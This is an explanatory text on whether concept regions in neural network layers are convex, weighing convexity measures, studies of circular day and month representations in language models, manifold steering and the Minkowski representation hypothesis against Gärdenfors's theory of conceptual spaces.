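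A curved change of coordinates can make a convex region non-convex. Colours with a hue between 0 and 180 degrees and a saturation between 10 and 12 form a rectangle if hue and saturation are ordinary axes. On the colour disc they form an arch, and the point halfway between its two ends is grey, which lies outside the arch. Each layer of a network can bend the space of the layer before it, so a class may be convex in one layer and not in another.

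### Two measures

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, developed two measures of convexity. The first, Euclidean convexity, works as follows for one layer and one class:

1. Take the inputs that the network assigns to the class, and record their activations in the layer.
2. Sample pairs of these activations, and place ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between each pair.
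3. Feed each of these points into the rest of the network and note the predicted class.
4. Compute the share of points that the network still assigns to the class, and average over all pairs.

For example, the XOR network gives the answer 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose any output below 0.5 counts as 0. Of ten evenly spaced points strictly between these two inputs, only four get the answer 0, so the score in the input plane is 0.4. In the hidden layer, the output is 0 all along the line between the two activations, so the score is 1.

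Some points on such a line may be activations that no input produces, like (1, 0.5) in the XOR network. Only the network can label these points, because a person would have no input to look at.

The second measure, graph convexity, uses only activations from real inputs. Each activation is a node in a graph, linked to its ten nearest neighbours, and the length of each link is the Euclidean distance between its two nodes. The score for two members of a class is the share of intermediate nodes on the shortest path between them that belong to the class. A directly linked pair scores 1, and a pair with no connecting path scores 0. The class's score is again the average over pairs.

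Suppose the points A (0, 0), B (0, 2), C (2, 3), D (4, 2) and E (4, 0) represent cats, and X (2, 0) represents a dog. If we link each point to its two nearest neighbours, to keep the example small, we get the ring A–B–C–D–E–X–A.

| Pairs of cats | Shortest path | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E | direct link | 1 each |
| A and C, B and D, C and E | through one cat | 1 each |
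| A and D | A–X–E–D | 0.5 |
| B and E | B–A–X–E | 0.5 |
| A and E | A–X–E | 0 |

The scores for the ten pairs add up to 8, so the graph convexity of the cats is 0.8. Without the dog, every path would run only through cats and the score would be 1, even if the network assigned the empty space between A and E to dogs. A class can therefore be convex in the graph without being convex in the Euclidean sense.

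Graph convexity also depends more on the choice of coordinates than Euclidean convexity does. Rotation and uniform scaling leave it unchanged, but other affine changes can alter it. If the vertical axis in the example is stretched to three times its length, A, E and X become each other's nearest neighbours, and so do B, C and D. The graph splits into two parts, the six pairs of cats with one cat in each part score 0, and the average drops to 0.4. Euclidean convexity would not change. Part of the graph score may therefore reflect the arbitrary scale of individual units.

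Tětková and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours from 3 to 20, which made little difference. The two measures correlate at 0.57 across classes, so they are related but far from interchangeable.

### What the output layer guarantees

A network that classifies usually ends with a linear layer and a softmax. The linear layer computes one score per class,

aₖ = wₖ₁z₁ + wₖ₂z₂ + …

where the z's are the activations of the last hidden layer. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities,

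pₖ = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …)

The class with the highest score also has the highest probability. Suppose one activation scores 5 for cat and 2 for dog, and another scores 3 for cat and 1 for dog. Because the scores are linear, the point halfway between them scores 4 for cat and 1.5 for dog. Cat also scores higher than dog at every other point between them, so the region that the network assigns to cats is convex.

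Tětková and colleagues prove this in general. Their proof does not depend on training, so a network with random weights would also score 100% on Euclidean convexity in its last hidden layer. The score is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything like a human concept.

The guarantee does not cover earlier layers. As *Into the Rabbit Hull* notes, networks with max(0, z) units divide their input space into convex pieces, and on each piece the network is linear. But a class can combine parts of several pieces. The XOR network has three pieces, where x₁ + x₂ is below 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. It outputs 0 wherever the sum is below 0.5 or above 1.5, so that class consists of two separate half-planes. A deep network can produce classes of almost any shape in its early layers. High Euclidean scores are less surprising in the last few hidden layers, because little computation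 remains before the linear output.

Using human labels also avoids the guarantee. *Convexity-based Pruning of Speech Representation Models* (2024) measures the graph convexity of the classes that people assigned to the data instead of those that the model predicts. If the model makes mistakes, the human classes need not be convex even in the last layer. But the two sets of labels coincide more as the model becomes more accurate, and for a nearly perfect classifier, flat borders separate the human classes too.

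Graph convexity in the last layer can also fall below 100% for the model's own classes, even though their regions are convex, because the data inside a region may be spread unevenly. If a class consists of two distant clusters, the shortest path between them may run through examples of another class just across the border.

### Results for five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues applied both measures to five networks that had learned from unlabelled data, a stage called pretraining. To get class predictions from each network, they trained a linear output layer on top and left the rest unchanged. They then compared it with a fine-tuned version, in which training on the labels also adjusted the hidden layers. The accuracy of the two versions and the graph convexity that the pretrained network gets with random labels were:

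| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Graph convexity with random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | data2vec | 1,000 | 47% | 84% | 0.13% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet | 4 | 72% | 77% | 25% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 60% | 69% | 5% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 85% | 94% | 13% |

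With random labels, the score is roughly 1 divided by the number of classes, because that is the chance that a node on the path has the right label. This makes raw scores hard to compare between domains with different numbers of classes.

Both kinds of convexity were well above these random scores in all five domains, and fine-tuning generally raised them further. The clearest figures are for blood cells, where graph convexity levelled off at 78.4% in the pretrained network and 98.9% in the fine-tuned one. Softmax does not guarantee graph convexity, so the 78.4% reflects how the pretrained network groups cell types it was not trained to label.

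The Euclidean scores are harder to judge because Tětková and colleagues report random scores only for the graph measure. For the wrist movements, the pretrained network already scored about 80% in the first layer measured and reached 100% in the last. Comparing these scores with 25% would be wrong, because the ends of every line lie in the class by definition, and nearby points will usually get the same label in any network whose output changes gradually. We should therefore expect a score well above 25% even without any special organisation.

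Before fine-tuning, graph convexity in the text network stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, while Euclidean convexity rose sharply in the second half of the network. If posts on the same topic were moving closer together, both scores should have risen. The pattern fits better with the later layers being closer to the linear output layer, which favours Euclidean convexity whether or not the data form groups.

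Random labels are also a weak baseline, because any tendency of similar inputs to lie close together is enough to beat them. Images of the same kind of blood cell, for example, resemble each other before any network has processed them. An untrained copy of the network would be a stricter control, as in the search for directions.

Graph convexity may largely measure good clustering, which conceptual spaces require but many other theories would also predict. The supplement to the published version, *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025), grouped 5,000 photographs in 24 ways with standard clustering methods, without using their labels. It then adjusted each grouping's graph convexity for the number of clusters. The adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with how much information the clusters carried about the true classes, and at 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient,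 a common measure of how compact and well separated clusters are.

A class can also form several separate clusters. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) studied text embeddings with Mapper, a method that divides data into small overlapping groups and links the groups that share points. After fine-tuning, over 98% of the connected components contained texts with only one predicted label, but texts with the same label were still in disconnected areas. This is compatible with the softmax guarantee, which applies to the whole space, including the empty parts between clusters. The claim that fine-tuning makes concepts convex is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether "concepts" refers to the regions or the data in them.

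### Whether convex classes are easier to learn

Gärdenfors argues that convexity helps people learn concepts from few examples. Tětková and colleagues tested a related idea, that classes which are more convex in the pretrained network have higher recall (the share of a class's members that the network classifies correctly) after fine-tuning. They found correlations of 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. They describe this as a strong association, but correlations of this size mean that convexity accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation in recall.

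The 2025 supplement gives the R² of a straight-line fit to the relation for graph convexity in the last layer, separately for each kind of data.

| Data | Number of classes | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 0.07 |
| Wrist movements | 4 | 0.69 |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 0.12 |
| Blood cells | 8 | 0.18 |
| All together, with 50 of the photograph classes | 92 | 0.27 |

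The high value for wrist movements is based on four points. For spoken digits, fine-tuning brought recall close to 100%, which left almost no variation in recall to explain. The combined figure is higher than most of the others, but it mixes differences between classes with differences between datasets. A dataset with few classes tends to have high convexity scores and may also be easier to classify, which would produce a correlation even if convexity made no difference within any dataset.

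The 1,000 photograph classes are the best test. An R² of 0.07 over so many classes is unlikely to be chance. Graph convexity averaged over all layers had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy, compared with no more than 0.08 for three estimates of intrinsic dimension, the number of parameters needed to describe a class's activations. So convexity helps a little to predict which classes a network will learn well.

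It is less clear that convexity helps the network learn. A class of distinctive objects would probably form a tidy cluster after pretraining and be easy to recognise after fine-tuning, even if neither caused the other. The experiment also did not test learning from few examples. The text network, for instance, was fine-tuned on 10,000 posts. Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, told Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn". The results support the claim that convexity emerges naturally better than the claim that it is fundamental.

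### Convexity and agreement with people

A network's classes could be convex even if the similarities between them differ from those people perceive. For example, apples, lemons, cars and aeroplanes could each form a compact, convex cluster, with the lemons next to the cars and far from the apples. A person would group the lemons with the apples.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the graph convexity of 27 broad categories in 12 vision models. The models were ViT, BEiT and data2vec, each in two sizes, before and after fine-tuning. The categories came from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of objects that people have sorted into these groups, and each was represented by 100 images. Because people assigned the labels, the softmax did not guarantee that the categories would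 be convex. Random labels would score about 4%.

To measure agreement with people, they used odd-one-out judgments, as Xu and colleagues did. They paired the two pictures whose activations had the highest cosine similarity and took the remaining picture as the model's choice.

Convexity and agreement rose together through the first half of the layers, with a correlation of 0.91. Agreement peaked around the middle and then declined. In the second half, convexity also levelled off or declined in the pretrained models, and its correlation with agreement was 0.4. In the fine-tuned models, convexity kept rising as agreement fell, and the correlation was −0.54.

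The high correlation in early layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because many properties of a network change steadily with depth, and any two that both increase will correlate across layers. The negative correlation in late layers is more informative, because it shows that convexity can increase while the layer's similarities become less like human similarity judgments.

In the last layers of the pretrained models, too, regions for human categories can be fairly convex even when the model's similarities barely match human similarity judgments. The smaller ViT had a convexity of 56.5%, far above the 4% for random labels, but it agreed with people's judgments only 34.7% of the time, barely more than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

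Dorszewski and colleagues then trained an affine transform, Wx + b, to make a layer's similarities match the human choices, and computed convexity again. The table gives the average change in convexity in percentage points.

| Layer | Agreement, pretrained | Convexity, pretrained | Agreement, fine-tuned | Convexity, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | +4.9 | +1.7 | +5.0 | +1.6 |
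| Middle | +9.7 | +0.4 | +9.1 | −2.2 |
| Last | +13.7 | +3.1 | +14.1 | −2.5 |

They take the gains in the pretrained models as a sign of a causal relation. But even the largest gain, 3.1 points, is much smaller than the 13.7-point gain in agreement, and convexity fell in one of the six models. An invertible affine transform cannot change Euclidean convexity. It can only change which activations are nearest neighbours, as stretching the axis did in the example with the cats. So if the transform was invertible, the 3.1-point gain reflects closer grouping of the images.

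Fine-tuning had the opposite effect, raising convexity in the last layer by an average of 26.9 points but agreement by only 0.6. Agreement rose by 6.6 and 10.0 points in the two ViT models, hardly changed in BEiT, and fell by 7.4 and 6.4 points in data2vec. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that a classifier has to keep classes apart but need not preserve the similarities between them. If so, training on labels would produce the regions of a conceptual space but not necessarily its distances.

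### The dispute over the criterion

These tests would matter less to the theory if human concepts did not have to be convex. Hernández Conde argues that the theory should stop requiring convexity, perhaps in favour of star-shapedness. A region is star-shaped if it contains a central point from which a straight line to any other point in the region stays inside it. The peanut-shaped category formed by two narrow Gaussian units was star-shaped around its middle but not convex. Connectedness is weaker still and requires only that the region be in one piece. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) concerns simple connectedness, which is stronger than connectedness but weaker than convexity. A simply connected region, such as a crescent, is in one piece, and any loop within it can shrink to a point without leaving the region.

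The main argument for convexity comes from prototypes. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* explains that convex regions have more and less central points, so some members of a concept should seem more typical than others. Conversely, if people classify things by the nearest prototype, the resulting regions should be convex.

Hernández Conde replies that prototypes imply only star-shapedness. Suppose an object O belongs to prototype P because no other prototype is as close, and let A lie between O and P. Anything that is closer to A than P is must also be closer to O than P is, by the triangle inequality. No other prototype is that close to O, so none is that close to A, and A also belongs to P. This proof works for a whole family of distance measures, the Minkowski distances

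d = (|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + |x₂ − y₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

with p of at least 1. Manhattan distance has p = 1 and Euclidean distance has p = 2. Only Euclidean distance ensures that the cells are convex as well.

He also questions whether human similarity is exactly Euclidean. In an experiment by Handel and Imai on integral dimensions, the best-fitting Minkowski exponent was p = 1.7. With differences of 3 and 4 on two dimensions, this gives a distance of 5.3, between the Euclidean 5 and the Manhattan 7. An exponent of 1.7 is close to the Euclidean value of 2, but it allows non-convex cells.

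Even Euclidean distance does not guarantee convex regions if people weight their prototypes. Someone who has met hundreds of dogs and one fox might require a closer match before calling an animal a fox. Hernández Conde illustrates this by multiplying the distance to a prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples. This doubles the distance to the fox prototype, so an animal is a fox only if it is less than about half as far from that prototype as from the dog prototype. The fox region is then a ball, and the dog region is everything around it, which is not convex.

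Other objections concern particular concepts. The overlap of two convex regions is always convex, but their union need not be. Apples can be red or green, but not orange, which lies between these colours. Swans are black or white, so their colours form two separate regions. A mountain has to be high in relation to its width, but nothing ensures that the combinations of height and width that qualify form a convex region.

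In *Convexity Is an Empirical Law in the Theory of Conceptual Spaces*, Gärdenfors (2019) replies that these objections rest on a misunderstanding of the criterion. He argues that convexity is a claim about human concepts that experiments can refute, so listing the ways it could be false shows how much it predicts. An earlier draft of the reply, *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, answers the objections one by one. Gärdenfors agrees that prototypes imply only star-shaped regions and proposes convexity as a stronger hypothesis. He denies that all regions come from Voronoi tessellations, since "long" and "short" are convex even though length has no prototypes. He considers it an empirical question which distance people use, and he knows of no psychological data that support the weighting by number of examples.

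This answers the general objections well, since convexity does not need to follow from prototype theory if it is a hypothesis. The answers about particular concepts are less convincing. Gärdenfors writes that colour does not help to define swans, since people would still call a yellow bird a swan if it were otherwise like one. That is plausible, but anyone who had not fixed the relevant domains beforehand could protect the criterion from any counterexample by declaring the troublesome domain irrelevant.

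Hernández Conde had also objected that the outline of an apple is not convex. Gärdenfors rightly replies that the criterion applies to the space of shapes, in which each outline is a single point. He adds that if apple outlines differ only in one radius, they form a convex set, because any radius between those of two apples gives another apple outline. But this is true of any family of shapes with one adjustable number, so it hardly tests the criterion. Gärdenfors concedes that the prediction about shapes is not directly testable until someone specifies the structure of the shape domain. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces: Naturalness or cognitive sparseness?*, question the use of convexity as a criterion of natural concepts.

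The network studies avoid the problem of specifying the space, because every input has a known position in every layer. But they share a circularity that Hernández Conde criticises in the evidence for convexity. Gärdenfors had cited a study by Jäger in which convex categories evolve through communication, but that study assumed Euclidean distance, which made convex categories inevitable. A classifier's linear output likewise makes the model's own classes convex in the last layer. By Gärdenfors's own standard, convexity has no empirical content when it is guaranteed in this way.

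The results are mixed in earlier layers and for human categories, where the prediction can fail. In the last layer of the pretrained vision models, the graph convexity of the 27 categories ranged from 20.2% to 58.7%. These scores are far higher than random labels would give, but far below full convexity, in which every point between two members belongs to the concept. The failures count against the theory only if these layers are conceptual spaces. Most of the categories are also named by nouns, so they would involve several domains, whereas Criterion P concerns properties within a single domain. A closer test would take one domain, such as colour, and measure whether the regions for red and green are convex in the part of the layer that represents it.

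A network also cannot show whether people represent black and white swans in one convex region. If it has one output for swans and classifies both kinds correctly, its last layer must place them in the same convex region, however different their colours are. The XOR network did the same with (0, 0) and (1, 1).

The Euclidean measure could at least help decide between convexity and star-shapedness. One would draw lines from each member to the class's prototype, such as its average activation, instead of between pairs of members. If early layers scored much higher on these lines than on lines between members, that would favour Hernández Conde's weaker criterion as a description of the network.

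## Curved and composite spaces, and whether networks use them

Both measures of convexity rely on straight-line distances, which suits a flat space. But some quality dimensions, such as hue, are circular.

### Days on a circle

The days of the week also form a circle, in the calendar and inside language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that need more than one direction. They found circles for the days and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to add days or months.

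Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1.

| Days apart | Straight-line distance | Distance along the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 |

Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is when measured along the circle, but only 2.2 times as far in a straight line. The midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday lies near the centre of the circle. The days nearest to it, Tuesday and Wednesday, are each 0.81 times the circle's radius away. This is almost as far as neighbouring days are from each other, so the midpoint does not clearly represent any day.

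Gärdenfors's theory can accommodate this, because it defines betweenness by distance and does not require the distance to be Euclidean. If we measure the shorter way round the circle, Tuesday lies between Monday and Thursday, and the weekend is a convex region. But the working week is not convex, because the shorter way from Friday to Monday passes through the weekend. Both would be convex on a line from Monday to Sunday. Whether a concept is convex can therefore depend on the shape of the dimension as well as on the measure of distance.

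### Distances along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, draw on conceptual spaces to ask whether curved distances inside a model match distances between its outputs. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. For each kind of question, they fitted a curve as follows:

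1. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt in layer 28, near the end of the model. They kept the 64 directions in which these activations vary most, which they found by principal component analysis (PCA).
2. They averaged the activations of all prompts with the same answer. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the average for Wednesday.
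3. They drew a smooth curve through the averages in order. The curve is a closed loop for days and months, and an open line for letters and ages.

They fitted another curve to the model's outputs. For a question about days, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

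If one output gives Friday 64% and Saturday 36%, and another gives them 36% and 64%, the outputs are 0.2 apart. Outputs with no answer in common are 1 apart, the maximum. A confident "Monday" is therefore about as far from a confident "Tuesday" as from a confident "Thursday". To get distances that reflect the order of the days, Wurgaft and colleagues added up small steps along the output curve. They then correlated these distances with two kinds of distance in the hidden layer.

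| Task | Along the curve in the layer | Along straight lines in the layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Straight-line distance is clearly a poor guide to the order of the ages. But the correlations along the curves are high partly because both curves visit the same answers in the same order, and distance along any curve grows with every step. Suppose four answers are 1, 2 and 1 apart along one curve and 2, 1 and 2 apart along the other. Every step that is short on one curve is long on the other, yet the six distances between the answers still correlate at 0.81. With 91 ages, such differences between single steps would mostly average out. A useful control would be to fit both curves through the answers in the same random order.

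### Moving activations along the curve

Even a genuine match between distances would not show that later layers use the position on the curve to produce the answer. Another part of the activation could determine the answer and vary with that position. To test this, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced activations and observed the outputs. They placed 50 points on a path between two averages, such as those for Tuesday and Friday, and inserted each point into the model while it processed 16 prompts.

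The model's answer moved through the days in order when the path followed the curve, but on a straight path the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some paths, unrelated words became more likely than any single answer.

A simple model shows why the path matters. It gives each of the seven days a score equal to 5 times the dot product of the current point and the day's position on the circle, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Halfway from Monday to Thursday along the circle, Tuesday and Wednesday get 48% each. At the midpoint of the straight line they are still the most likely days, but they get only 29% each, and the rest is spread over the other five. The jumps in Llama suggest that the days also differ in directions outside the plane of the circle, so that the midpoint of Monday and Thursday resembles those two days more than Tuesday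 or Wednesday.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues compared each one with the nearest point q on the output curve and added up

−ln(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

over the 50 points. The sum in brackets is 1 if the two outputs are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The last two columns show how closely the path they found, and the straight line itself, follow the curve in the hidden layer.

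| Task | Total departure, curve | Total departure, straight line | R² of path found | R² of straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The departure is almost three times as large on the straight path, but for weekdays it is small on both. The straight path's total of 0.93, divided over 50 points, corresponds to a typical overlap of 98% with the output curve, compared with 99% for the curved path. This makes sense if the straight path produces one of the two end days for most of its length and switches quickly between them. The difference is much larger for ages, where the overlap is 76% on the straight path and 90% on the curved one.

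The comparison is also uneven. On the curved path, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 selected components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. On the straight path, they replaced the entire activation, which erased whatever else it contained and may have caused some of the unnatural outputs. The backward search kept the rest of the activation, and its path still bent away from the straight line towards the curve. It is therefore better evidence that the last layers depend on the curved arrangement, although the match for ages is weak.

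### Two dimensions and a moving car

The same method works with two dimensions. In one experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a long list of the words visited by a random walk on the grid. The model learned from the list which words were neighbours. Moving the activation along one coordinate of a fitted surface changed the predicted position along that coordinate and left the other coordinate almost unchanged, as two quality dimensions should. But Wurgaft and colleagues used the grid coordinates to fit the surface, so the experiment shows that the model can use these dimensions but doesn't show that a researcher could have discovered them without the coordinates.

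Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a small network that predicts the next frame of a video in which a car drives up a hill. Distances along the fitted curve of car positions correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, the researchers calculated these outputs themselves. They derived the probability of each position from the distance between the activation and the average activation for that position, much as a normalised RBF network does, so the outputs were bound to reflect the arrangement of the activations. The frames generated by the network are more convincing, because the car moved smoothly up the hill along the curve but became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place along the straight line.

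Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose small domains with known values, and that the model's answers named those values directly. For concepts such as persuasion, a researcher would not know the order of the values in advance and could not read it from single words. The team also studied only how a layer affects the final output. They left for later work the quantities a model uses to reach an answer, such as the shape of an object whose weight it has to predict.

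### What lies between two days

A curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week also contains infinitely many points that are not the average for any day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether these points have any meaning in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the activation of the day's name around the circle in layer 2, and observed the effects near the end of the model.

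Movements of equal size hardly changed the output near each day but changed it a lot between days, so the response resembled a staircase with seven steps. The response was smoother in layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had worked. Gupta and colleagues expect late layers to represent the model's prediction rather than the day itself, and probabilities can shift smoothly between two answers even if nothing lies between the two days.

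Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle represents time continuously, so Monday evening should lie slightly towards Tuesday. When Gupta and colleagues tested 22 clock times with each day, later times shifted the activation towards the next day, but by no more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. Almost all the variation due to clock time (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. When the model had to predict the hour of a train's departure, moving the activation along the circle had almost no effect, but moving it equally far along the separate time-of-day direction changed the prediction by one or two hours.

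Activations from 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text, each ending in the name of a day, formed seven clusters with little in between. Some clustering is expected because there are only seven possible final words. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem in the test with uncertain sentences by reading the activation at the full stop. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", changing the degree of uncertainty mainly moved the activation along a line from the centre towards a day, not from one day to the other.

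This arrangement resembles the colour disc, with the day in place of hue and the model's certainty in place of saturation. Wurgaft and colleagues found something similar in a larger Llama model. Harder additions made the model less certain, and the averages for different levels of difficulty formed a stack of circles.

Dimensions in the theory of conceptual spaces can be discrete, as kinship is, so discrete days are compatible with the theory. But the fitted curve then includes points that are not part of the dimension. No input produces most of the points on the curve, just as no input produces (1, 0.5) in the XOR network.

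Other quantities are continuous, so intermediate points have a clear meaning. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a language model's predictions of numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. They tried to move the mean from 300 to 500 by steering towards the activations for 700. Steering in a straight line gave predictions with the right mean but much too wide a spread. (An equal mixture of the distributions around 300 and 700 has a standard deviation of 224.) Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with artificial data, the advantage of curved over straight steering grows with the curvature of the space.

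### Straight axes that are not independent

A space can also lack independent dimensions without being curved. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined the input vectors for single words in Gemma 3, a family of open language models. They defined 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, by the average difference between the vectors of opposite words. The positions of 301 words on these scales correlated with human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7. Three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55% of the variation on all 28 scales, and surveys of people show a similar pattern.

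Two qualities can be correlated even if their axes are perpendicular. Red apples may tend to be sweet, but painting an apple red does not change its taste. In the model, the axes themselves are not perpendicular. If two axes of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.4, moving a word by 1 along one of them also moves it by 0.4 along the other. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this by moving words along one scale and measuring how the model's answers changed on another. Moving "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to describe it as kind, and across scales these side effects were proportional to the cosine similarity.

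The slant seems to carry information about meaning. When Kozlowski and colleagues removed the correlations between directions, agreement with the human ratings fell by about a fifth. So these scales are good candidates for qualities that people recognise, but they do not vary independently of one another.

### Tokens as sums of mixtures

Gärdenfors's full theory describes a thing by its position in several domains at once. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues propose a way in which a single activation could combine such positions. They studied DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, which cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. According to their Minkowski representation hypothesis, which they describe as a possible working version of Gärdenfors's theory, a layer contains a set of fixed points called archetypes, divided into groups.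 A token is a sum of mixtures, one from each of a few groups:

token = (z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …) + (z′₁b₁ + z′₂b₂ + …) + …

The a's are the archetypes of one group, and the b's are the archetypes of another. Within each group, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so each mixture is a point in the smallest convex region containing the group's archetypes. A token could combine a position among animals with one among colours and one among textures. The set of all possible sums is called the Minkowski sum of the regions.

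Suppose the animal group is a triangle with the archetypes rabbit (0, 0), fox (4, 0) and cat (0, 4), and the colour group is a square with the archetypes white (0, 0), brown (2, 0), black (2, 2) and grey (0, 2).

| Animal | Colour | Token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox (4, 0) | Brown (2, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Half fox, half cat (2, 2) | Half brown, half black (2, 1) | (4, 3) |
| Rabbit (0, 0) | Brown (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
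| Half rabbit, half fox (2, 0) | White (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

The possible tokens fill a pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (6, 2), (2, 6) and (0, 6). The brown animals form a triangle within it and the rabbits form a square, so both concepts are convex, as Criterion P requires. But a brown rabbit has the same token as a white animal halfway between a rabbit and a fox, because both groups share one plane. If each group had its own plane in a four-dimensional space, every token would determine both mixtures.

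The groups roughly match Gärdenfors's domains. The archetypes match prototypes less well, because they are the corners of a region. A prototype in a Voronoi tessellation usually lies inside its cell, with less typical members around it. Here, the pure rabbit is at one extreme and everything else in the group is a mixture.

The position of a patch within the image is a plausible group. In the early layers of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues could read each patch's exact position from its token almost perfectly. In the last layers, position occupied only about two dimensions. They compare this to a change from separate detectors for each place to a horizontal and a vertical axis. If they are right, the same model uses both ways of coding a quality, with tuned units in its early layers and graded axes in its last ones.

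### Mixing without fixed regions

The main theoretical argument for the hypothesis comes from attention. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors from all the patches, and a softmax ensures that the weights are positive and add up to 1. Its output therefore lies in the smallest convex region containing those vectors. The model then adds the outputs of several heads, which gives a point in the Minkowski sum of their regions.

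This is correct but does not establish the hypothesis, because the vectors a head mixes come from the current image. If one image supplies (0, 0) and (4, 0) and another supplies (0, 4) and (4, 4), the head's outputs lie on two different line segments. Neither pair is a fixed set of archetypes such as "rabbit", "fox" and "cat". An untrained network with attention mixes vectors in the same way, so convex mixing alone is not evidence of learned concepts. The argument also covers only the output of attention, but the model adds each token's earlier activation and the output of its MLP to this. Finally, all heads contribute to every token, whereas under the hypothesis only a few groups are active at a time.

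The argument needs support from the experiments on DINOv2. In the most striking one, Fel and colleagues reconstructed the tokens of an image as mixtures of archetypes. With about ten archetypes, the error was lower than that of a sparse autoencoder that used eight of its 32,000 directions for each token.

However, they fitted the ten archetypes separately to every image, while the autoencoder had to use the same directions for all images. Mixtures of ten points also span at most nine dimensions, and PCA with nine dimensions would reconstruct the same tokens at least as well, because it finds the best-fitting nine-dimensional flat space. The result therefore shows mainly that the tokens of a single image vary in few dimensions. They also used only one group of archetypes, so the result does not test whether tokens are sums over several groups. A more direct test would be to fit the archetypes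 to some images and use them to reconstruct others.

Fel and colleagues also found that straight lines between tokens quickly move away from the data, whereas paths through neighbouring tokens stay close to it. The result for paths is unsurprising, because they go from one real token to the next. The result for straight lines seems to conflict with the hypothesis. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex, so every point on a straight line between two possible tokens should also be possible. There are two possible explanations. Tokens may be so sparse in a large region that most of it looks empty, or different images may activate different groups, in which case the whole space is a union of convex regions and need not be convex. Archetypes that tend to be active together also formed clusters, as expected if they belong to groups. Fel and colleagues call all of this preliminary evidence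 and note that other geometries could produce the same observations.

### One sum, many sets of parts

Even if the hypothesis is true, a layer's activations do not uniquely determine the groups. The colour square in the example is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, each of length 2. The pentagon is therefore both the sum of a triangle and a square and the sum of a triangle and two line segments. Colour is a single group with four archetypes in the first description, but two groups with two archetypes each in the second. The horizontal segment can also be divided in infinitely many ways, such as into segments of length 1 and 1, or 0.5 and 1.5.

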